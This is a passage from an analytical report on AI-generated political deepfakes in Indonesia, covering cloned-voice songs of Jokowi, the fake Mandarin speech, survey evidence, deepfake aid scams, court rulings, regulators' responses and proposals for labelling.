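Wihardja and Nuurrianti Jalli later read the survey more optimistically, writing in Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that 60 to 75 percent of those interviewed "could identify" the deepfakes. Those people had chosen "doubtful", which isn't the same as recognising a fake. Interviewers played no genuine recording for comparison, so someone who distrusts every political video would have given the same answers as someone who could hear that a voice was faked.

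Fulcrum also reports that 14.5 percent believed the Suharto speech was authentic, even though he had been dead for sixteen years. Some people may have taken it for an old recording, and others may have said yes without much thought. If careless answers make up much of the 14.5 percent, they presumably inflate the other figures too, and the share who really believed the Paloh recording may be well below the reported 17.6 percent.

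The survey did not test a song. The closest item was the Arabic speech, which also made a politician appear to have a harmless talent he lacked. But the speech looked like news, while Jokowi's "Asmalibrasi" was plainly entertainment.

### Whether a flattering fake helps a politician

A politician has an obvious reason to fight a recording like Paloh's, but much less reason to fight one that makes him sound gifted. Prabowo came close to admitting this in 2026 when, according to ANTARA, he said in remarks about the fake singing videos that some such content had at first seemed potentially advantageous. The report doesn't make clear who had thought so, and it isn't evidence that his team spread any of it, but it suggests why nobody hurried to object.

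Such fakes may help a candidate because people enjoy them, share them and come to like the person in them, whether or not they believe what they hear. The gemoy cartoon is the best evidence for this. Fika Juliana Putri, a 19-year-old shopkeeper in East Jakarta, told reporters that her main reason for voting for Prabowo was that he was gemoy, and she can't have thought the cartoon was real. In a January poll, more than 60 percent of voters of her generation supported him.

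But unlike an anonymous song, the cartoon was the centrepiece of a paid national campaign. It also came alongside real videos of Prabowo dancing, which drew millions of views, and the implicit support of a popular president. Ismail Fahmi, the social media analyst, told Rayda that people liked the cute image at first, but that the mood turned when they saw Prabowo lose his temper in the debates. The election result suggests that the damage was limited, but Fahmi's observation indicates that voters compare an invented personality with the one they see on television.

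India offers a closer parallel because the politician whose voice was faked was running for office. In late 2023, before a national election, AI songs in the voice of Prime Minister Narendra Modi spread on Instagram. Nover, in *Deepfake it till you make it*, reported that a cover of a Bollywood song drew 3.4 million views. He also cited a suggestion by the magazine Rest of World that versions in regional languages could help Modi, a Hindi speaker, reach people who don't speak Hindi. Nover considered this "more innocuous" than the usual deceptive deepfake. But the songs carried no label, according to Context, and Modi himself called deepfakes a "big concern".

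The Modi songs in Tamil or Bengali could help a candidate in a way the Jokowi covers could not, because they addressed voters in their own language, and a listener who took one for real might conclude that the prime minister had made an effort for them. Jokowi singing "Cupid" suggested no such effort, and he wasn't on the ballot. At most, the covers kept an already popular president well liked, and some of that goodwill may have passed to his son's ticket, though no evidence found so far shows that it did.

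Most people who heard the early covers probably knew they were jokes and discounted them, since the fun lay in the president not having sung them. That awareness becomes less reliable as a clip spreads. In September 2026, the Philippine fact-checkers at VERA Files had to debunk a ten-second video of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. singing about floods in Manila (*FACT CHECK*, 2026). The video came from a Facebook page that posts AI satire, but other users had since shared it. That 14.5 percent accepted the Suharto video despite its labels also suggests that audiences do not always discount fakes.

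People may laugh at an obvious fake and still feel friendlier towards the man in it. Asking whether people believed a fake doesn't measure that effect, but the survey data would allow a rough check, since the same 1,919 people rated the candidates in November and again in February. Muhtadi and Wihardja do not report whether those who had seen the Arabic speech warmed to Prabowo more than those who hadn't. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because his admirers may have been the most likely to see the speech.

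## What regulators said and did, from 2023 to 2026

Kominfo, the KPU and Bawaslu are not known to have commented on the songs. Kominfo came closest, apparently around 10 June 2023, six weeks after "Asmalibrasi" appeared, when Usman Kansong, one of its directors general, asked the public to report political disinformation made with AI. Adam's *Cara Kominfo Cegah Penyebaran Berita Hoaks yang Dibuat oleh AI* quotes his examples, which included imitations of politicians' voices. The Jokowi covers fit that description well enough, but Usman named no song and asked only for reports of disinformation.

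He also said the ministry would deal with false content by teaching people to use social media well, removing or publicly correcting falsehoods, and working with Bawaslu, prosecutors and the police on violations. This plan hardly fits a joke song, since correcting it would only have meant announcing that the president had not recorded it.

The KPU had said that same month that AI was outside its remit. Bawaslu's chairman, Rahmat Bagja, told Rayda shortly before the vote that his agency was monitoring election videos, deciding which were hoaxes, and working with Kominfo and the platforms to remove disinformation. Neither body is known to have made a decision about a song.

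### The Mandarin speech

Kominfo responded to the fake Mandarin speech of October 2023. The 80-second video surfaced on YouTube, according to Rayda. It came down almost at once, but copies spread through messaging services, particularly among critics who wanted to portray the president as pro-China.

On 26 October Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, Kominfo's director general of informatics applications, said the ministry had matched the footage of Jokowi apparently speaking Mandarin to a video that the US-Indonesia Society had posted on YouTube on 13 November 2015, after a dinner in his honour. Semuel said Jokowi had spoken Indonesian at the dinner, so someone had changed the audio. Rayda says the original speech was in English. Both accounts support the ministry's conclusion, since neither says he spoke Mandarin.

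Tempo quoted Semuel as calling the video "misleading content" that "allegedly" used deepfake technology. The ministry had shown that the speech was false by finding the original, and seems only to have inferred that AI was involved. Finding the original is more dependable than using the detectors available for politicians' speech, but it doesn't work when a forger generates a voice from typed text and borrows no footage.

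The ministry did not explain why it corrected the speech and ignored the songs. A likely reason is that the speech, unlike a song such as "Cupid", seemed to support the long-standing accusation by Jokowi's opponents that he served China. In *Urgensi Pengaturan Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Undang-Undang Pemilu*, a 2025 law article in the Indonesian parliament's journal, Hadi and Gandryani argue that people who believed the video became more convinced that the accusation was true.

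The day after Semuel's explanation, the communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, warned that election hoaxes damaged democracy and could divide the country. He said Kominfo had found 98 so far in 2023, compared with 10 in all of 2022, and had asked Meta, Facebook's owner, to remove 454 pieces of content. Gutzy Asia's *Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Information alerts public of surge* (2023) calls the increase alarming, though some rise was to be expected as the election approached. Budi Arie urged people to check sensational news before forwarding it. Semuel added that AI was making hoaxes more sophisticated and recommended relying on trusted sources, including the mainstream press.

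In November, their colleague Nezar Patria, the deputy minister, cited a count of 95,820 deepfake videos worldwide, 550 percent more than in 2019, and warned about fraud, pornography targeting women, and disinformation aimed at vulnerable groups. VOI's *Kominfo Anticipates Deepfake Abuse To Vulnerable Groups* (2023) reported these remarks. VOI also reported him saying on 5 December that deepfakes had contributed greatly to "information disorder". The count covers every kind of deepfake, so it is poor evidence of a danger to the Indonesian election.

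Kominfo relied mainly on having content removed. Since 2018 it had used a program called AIS to search the internet for harmful content, and the ministry gave platforms 48 hours to take down what AIS flagged. It told GovInsider that 3,235 election-related hoaxes had circulated since 17 July 2023 and that 1,971 of them, about 61 percent, had been removed. The ministry did not separate AI-made hoaxes from the rest, and it had no technology specifically for identifying deepfakes.

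### A friendly song under the law of 2024

When Indonesians voted in February 2024, the KPU had no rule on AI. Its guidelines for online campaigning prohibited hate speech, defamation and false information, as BenarNews reported in January. Jeirry Sumampow of the Indonesian Voters Committee wanted detailed rules, including on whether campaigns could use talking images or depict people who had died.

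The 2017 election law barred candidates from attacking their opponents, but Rayda reported that officials could apply it to an AI-made attack only if they could prove its makers had direct links to a campaign team. Khoirunnisa Nur Agustyati of Perludem pointed out that the people responsible could still be punished under other laws. The information and electronic transactions law and the penal code criminalised certain kinds of libel, slander and disinformation.

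None of this applies well to a fake that flatters someone. Titi Anggraini, an election law expert at the University of Indonesia, told Rayda that the laws barred material that defamed a candidate, provoked unrest or threatened violence. She said a friendly fake was still disinformation, but that the law was "not yet equipped" to deal with it. She was talking about the Arabic speeches and the Suharto video, and the case against a song is even weaker.

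The election law defines a campaign as an activity in which election participants, or people they appoint, try to persuade voters by offering a vision, mission, programme or "self-image". An anonymous fan's cover of "Asmalibrasi" in Jokowi's voice falls outside this definition, because Jokowi was not a candidate and nobody had appointed the fan. If Prabowo's team had commissioned a cover to make him likeable, it would arguably have counted as campaigning, because it would have offered voters his self-image. Even then, the cover would not have attacked anyone, and no rule required a label.

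The information law would probably not have reached it either. According to GovInsider, edited content counts as a hoax if its maker intended to spread false news, and the authorities can prosecute only if someone reports an offence or a loss. Someone who wanted listeners to think the song was real might have that intention, unlike a fan making a joke, but a politician is unlikely to report a song that flatters him.

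### Who owns the song, and who owns the voice

Copyright law protects songwriters but does not address whether a cover deceives voters. Anggiani and Putri, in *Analisis Yuridis Penyalahgunaan Voice Cloning Berbasis AI Dalam Lagu Cover*, agree with Sari and Sulistiyono that a commercial cover needs a licence, but argue that a non-commercial one does not infringe copyright. They also doubt that the output of a voice-cloning program qualifies as a protected work of its own, because Indonesian law ties a work to a human creator's personal character. On this reading, Soegi Bornean's songwriters would have a claim over the "Asmalibrasi" cover only if the uploader earned money from it.

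Anggiani and Putri give the example of "Aku Masih Seperti Yang Dulu" ("I'm Still the Way I Was") covered in Prabowo's voice. It was posted by AI Cover Song, a YouTube channel with about 267,000 subscribers and 120 covers, and passed 1.3 million views. This is better evidence that such covers exist than Prabowo's own recollections, because it gives a title and an uploader. But Anggiani and Putri give no upload date and consulted their other online sources in August 2025, so the cover may have been posted after the election. The video's title includes the words "AI Cover", so at least this uploader told viewers what they were hearing.

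Anggiani and Putri make a bolder argument from the 2022 personal data law. The law gives special protection to biometric data, the physical or behavioural characteristics that can uniquely identify a person. Anyone who processes such data needs a legal basis, such as the person's explicit written or recorded consent. If a voice is biometric data, training a model on Jokowi's speeches without asking him could break the law, even if the song is flattering, free and clearly labelled. Penalties include warnings, orders to stop processing or delete the data, and fines.

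The argument is plausible. The law's definition gives facial images and fingerprints as examples, and extending it to voices is a reasonable inference, but no case has come to light in which the authorities applied the law to an AI cover. The law also protects the owner of the voice rather than the audience, so a politician could consent to a flattering fake that misled voters.

In practice, uploaders and platforms decided whether to label AI audio. The sources found so far do not show which platforms required a label when the Jokowi covers spread in spring 2023.

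### The circular and the court ruling

Kominfo's first formal step on AI was a circular on ethics, number 9 of 2023. The minister, Budi Arie, signed it on 19 December and announced it three days later, according to VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2023). In its magazine, Kominfo listed transparency, accountability, democracy, security and humanity among the principles and said the circular was meant for organisations and companies that use AI. Budi Arie said it was addressed to businesses and to public and private operators of electronic systems, according to ANTARA's *Kemenkominfo luncurkan pedoman etika AI*. He also said foreign platforms such as Meta and Google should follow it, as Djawanews' *Resmi Kominfo Terbitkan Surat Edaran Etika Kecerdasan Buatan* reported.

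Budi Arie said at the launch that the circular was ethical guidance without legal force, that existing information and data laws would apply to violations, and that the ministry was drafting binding rules, according to VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*. No account of the circular found so far mentions cloned voices. A company that followed its transparency principle might label the audio its software produced, but the circular was not addressed to fans using free programs at home.

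The Constitutional Court went further on 2 January 2025, nearly eleven months after the vote. Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer and registered voter who had also criticised the Suharto video, brought the case. At a hearing on 21 December 2023, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025), he argued that nothing in the election law stopped candidates from polishing their image with AI and presenting the result as authentic. The judges partly agreed, ruling that any photos or images in the "self-image" a candidate offers voters must be original, recent and not "excessively" manipulated with AI.

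The ruling does not cover voices. Gugum had asked for a ban on manipulated voices as well as pictures or, failing that, a clearly readable notice on campaign material made with AI. According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), the judges said that adding this to the law's list of campaign materials would mean writing a new rule, and that lawmakers could consider it when they revised the election law. Hadi and Gandryani say the case concerned photos or videos, but only photos and images appear in the operative text.

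The omission is hard to justify on the Court's own reasoning. The Court worried that excessive manipulation could make voters more familiar with a candidate and more loyal to him, and raise their opinion of his quality. An AI voice that sings well could do the same for a candidate who cannot sing. The ruling also binds election participants but not their anonymous admirers, and the summary does not define "excessively". It is unclear, for example, whether the rule would prohibit the gemoy cartoon, which greatly altered Prabowo's appearance but misled nobody about what he looked like.

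In an article published in November 2025, Hadi and Gandryani found that parliament had still not passed a general law on AI or added a provision on it to the election law. They concluded that this had made it difficult for the KPU and Bawaslu to deal with misuse of AI in 2024. They recommended a law on AI and a revised election law, which the two agencies could then turn into technical rules and a code of ethics. The search for this report found no official text showing a change by December 2026, but it could easily have missed a recent rule.

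### From jokes to fraud

After the presidential election, during the 2024 race for governor of Central Java, a recording circulated in which a voice said to be Jokowi's promised that one candidate, Ahmad Luthfi, would join Prabowo's cabinet if he won. Jokowi's aide denied that the voice was Jokowi's, as ANTARA's *Rekaman suara mirip Joko Widodo terkait Ahmad Luthfi dipastikan hoaks* reported. People who heard "Asmalibrasi" had feared that a fake Jokowi would intervene in an election, and this recording came close to that. But the aide's denial does not show that AI produced the recording, and a human mimic could have made it.

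There is much better evidence that AI was used in a fraud that followed Prabowo's inauguration in October 2024. In an Instagram video posted that November, he appeared to ask who had not yet received aid from him. People who answered had to contact a WhatsApp number and pay an "administrative fee" of 250,000 to 1 million rupiah (about $15 to $60) for aid that never came. The scheme had victims in 20 provinces, according to The Jakarta Post's *Victims swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP. Police arrested one suspect who had made about $4,000 and detained another over a separate deepfake scam.

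Similar videos kept circulating after the arrests. AFP found at least 22 TikTok accounts promoting the scheme, and one video had 7.5 million views, more than the first "Asmalibrasi" post got on Twitter in its first six weeks. TikTok said it had removed one video and the account behind it under its ban on misleading posts, and would remove others that broke its rules. Meta did not respond.

These payments are stronger evidence that people believed the videos than likes or survey answers are, because people lost money by being wrong. They do not show how common the belief was, since AFP does not say how many victims there were in total, and the people most likely to pay were presumably those who most needed the aid. The law was much clearer about these scams than about the songs. Taking money by deception is a crime whether or not AI is involved, so the hard part was finding the culprits and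 keeping up with new videos.

Prabowo has spoken about fakes at least twice as president. ANTARA (2025) reported that in Bandung in October 2025 he mentioned the singing videos and fake speeches in Mandarin and Arabic, and complained that people also misused old footage. He may have meant the Arabic speech from the campaign, but that would not establish when the singing videos were made.

Prabowo repeated the examples at a cabinet meeting in 2026. "It happens to me often," he said of AI making people say things they had never said. By then he was describing a threat to the state, saying that an enemy once needed troops or bombs but could now perhaps rely on slander and hoaxes on social media, where one person could run enough accounts to make a small group look like a crowd (ANTARA, 2026). ANTARA's report mentions no new rule on AI. The AI videos of him singing are a weak example of this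 danger, as they seem to have done him no harm.

### Parody, arrests and the case for labels

Officials who see fakes as a threat to the state may also treat satire as a crime. In 2025 the national police arrested a student at the Bandung Institute of Technology over an AI-generated meme of Jokowi and Prabowo kissing. SAFEnet, a Southeast Asian digital rights group, said in *The Creator of the Jokowi-Prabowo Meme Must Not Be Criminalized!* that the student faced up to 12 years in prison, and called the arrest a blatant violation of international standards on free expression. The police later suspended the detention, but this did not satisfy SAFEnet. Jokowi told Maharani (2025), in *'Gone too far'*, that the meme was democracy in the digital era but had crossed a line, and that he would not take legal action.

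The objection has a long history. Human Rights Monitor's *Constitutional Court Ruling on ITE Law* (2025) counts more than 500 people reported under the information law's disputed provisions between 2013 and 2022, and says the law's vague wording had been used against activists and journalists. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court narrowed the law. APSN (2025), a website that republishes Indonesian news, reports that institutions can no longer count as victims of defamation, and that the Court redefined the "public unrest" needed in cases about online hoaxes. These changes give some protection to critics of the government, but less to people who parody politicians, because politicians, as individuals, can still complain of defamation.

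Golkar has objected to some jokes about its chairman, Bahlil Lahadalia, and embraced others. In October 2025, two Golkar youth wings reported several social media accounts to the Jakarta police over memes about him that they considered racist and slanderous. A party official denied that this was an attempt to silence criticism, according to VOI's *Golkar Calls The AMPG-AMPI Report To The Police Not Silence Criticism* (2025). Seven months later, the AI song "Mas Bahlil Ganteng" ("Handsome Brother Bahlil") spread across TikTok, Instagram and WhatsApp. Golkar embraced the song but denied any part in making it. Bahlil said he hoped to meet its creator over a meal, and Jokowi posted a video of visitors dancing to it outside his house.

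The song has an original AI-generated tune and lyrics apparently assembled from online comments, so it is not an AI cover. Nothing suggests that it copies Bahlil's voice. It is not pure flattery either. Asia News Network explains that its initials, MBG, are also those of Prabowo's free school meals programme, which was then in trouble over food poisoning and a corruption inquiry. The memes may well have been nastier than the song. Still, if the person being mocked decides which jokes go to the police, people who make unflattering ones run a greater risk, whatever technology they use.

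OECD's *AI-Generated Manipulated Video of President Prabowo Leads to Arrest in Cimahi* describes the arrest, reportedly in August 2026, of a West Java man who allegedly used AI to alter images of Prabowo in a provocative video. He reportedly faced charges of identity theft and spreading misinformation. The entry is machine-written, and no police statement or press report has turned up to confirm it. It omits the video's claims and whether the video contained a cloned voice, so it is unclear whether the police were stopping a deception or punishing a parody.

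Labels would interfere less with speech than arrests do. Before the vote, Nurul Amalia of Perludem proposed that the KPU and Bawaslu jointly require campaigns to put a disclaimer on anything they made with AI. Such a rule would have allowed the gemoy cartoon and the Suharto video with a disclaimer. It could also have covered a cloned singing voice, and officials would not have had to decide whether a song was funny, flattering or defamatory.

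A labelling duty limited to campaigns would not have covered the Jokowi songs, which came from ordinary users. Extending the duty to everyone would cover them, but then a teenager who forgot a hashtag would be breaking the law, and past use of the information law gives reason to worry about whom the police would pursue. The platforms could instead add labels themselves and keep them on when users share a clip, at least within their own apps. Some viewers would ignore the label, as some evidently did with the Suharto clip, and forgers would leave it out if they could. A duty limited to campaigns would therefore do little against anonymous fakes like the Paloh recording, but it would apply to the people with the most to gain from a flattering voice, who are also the easiest to identify.
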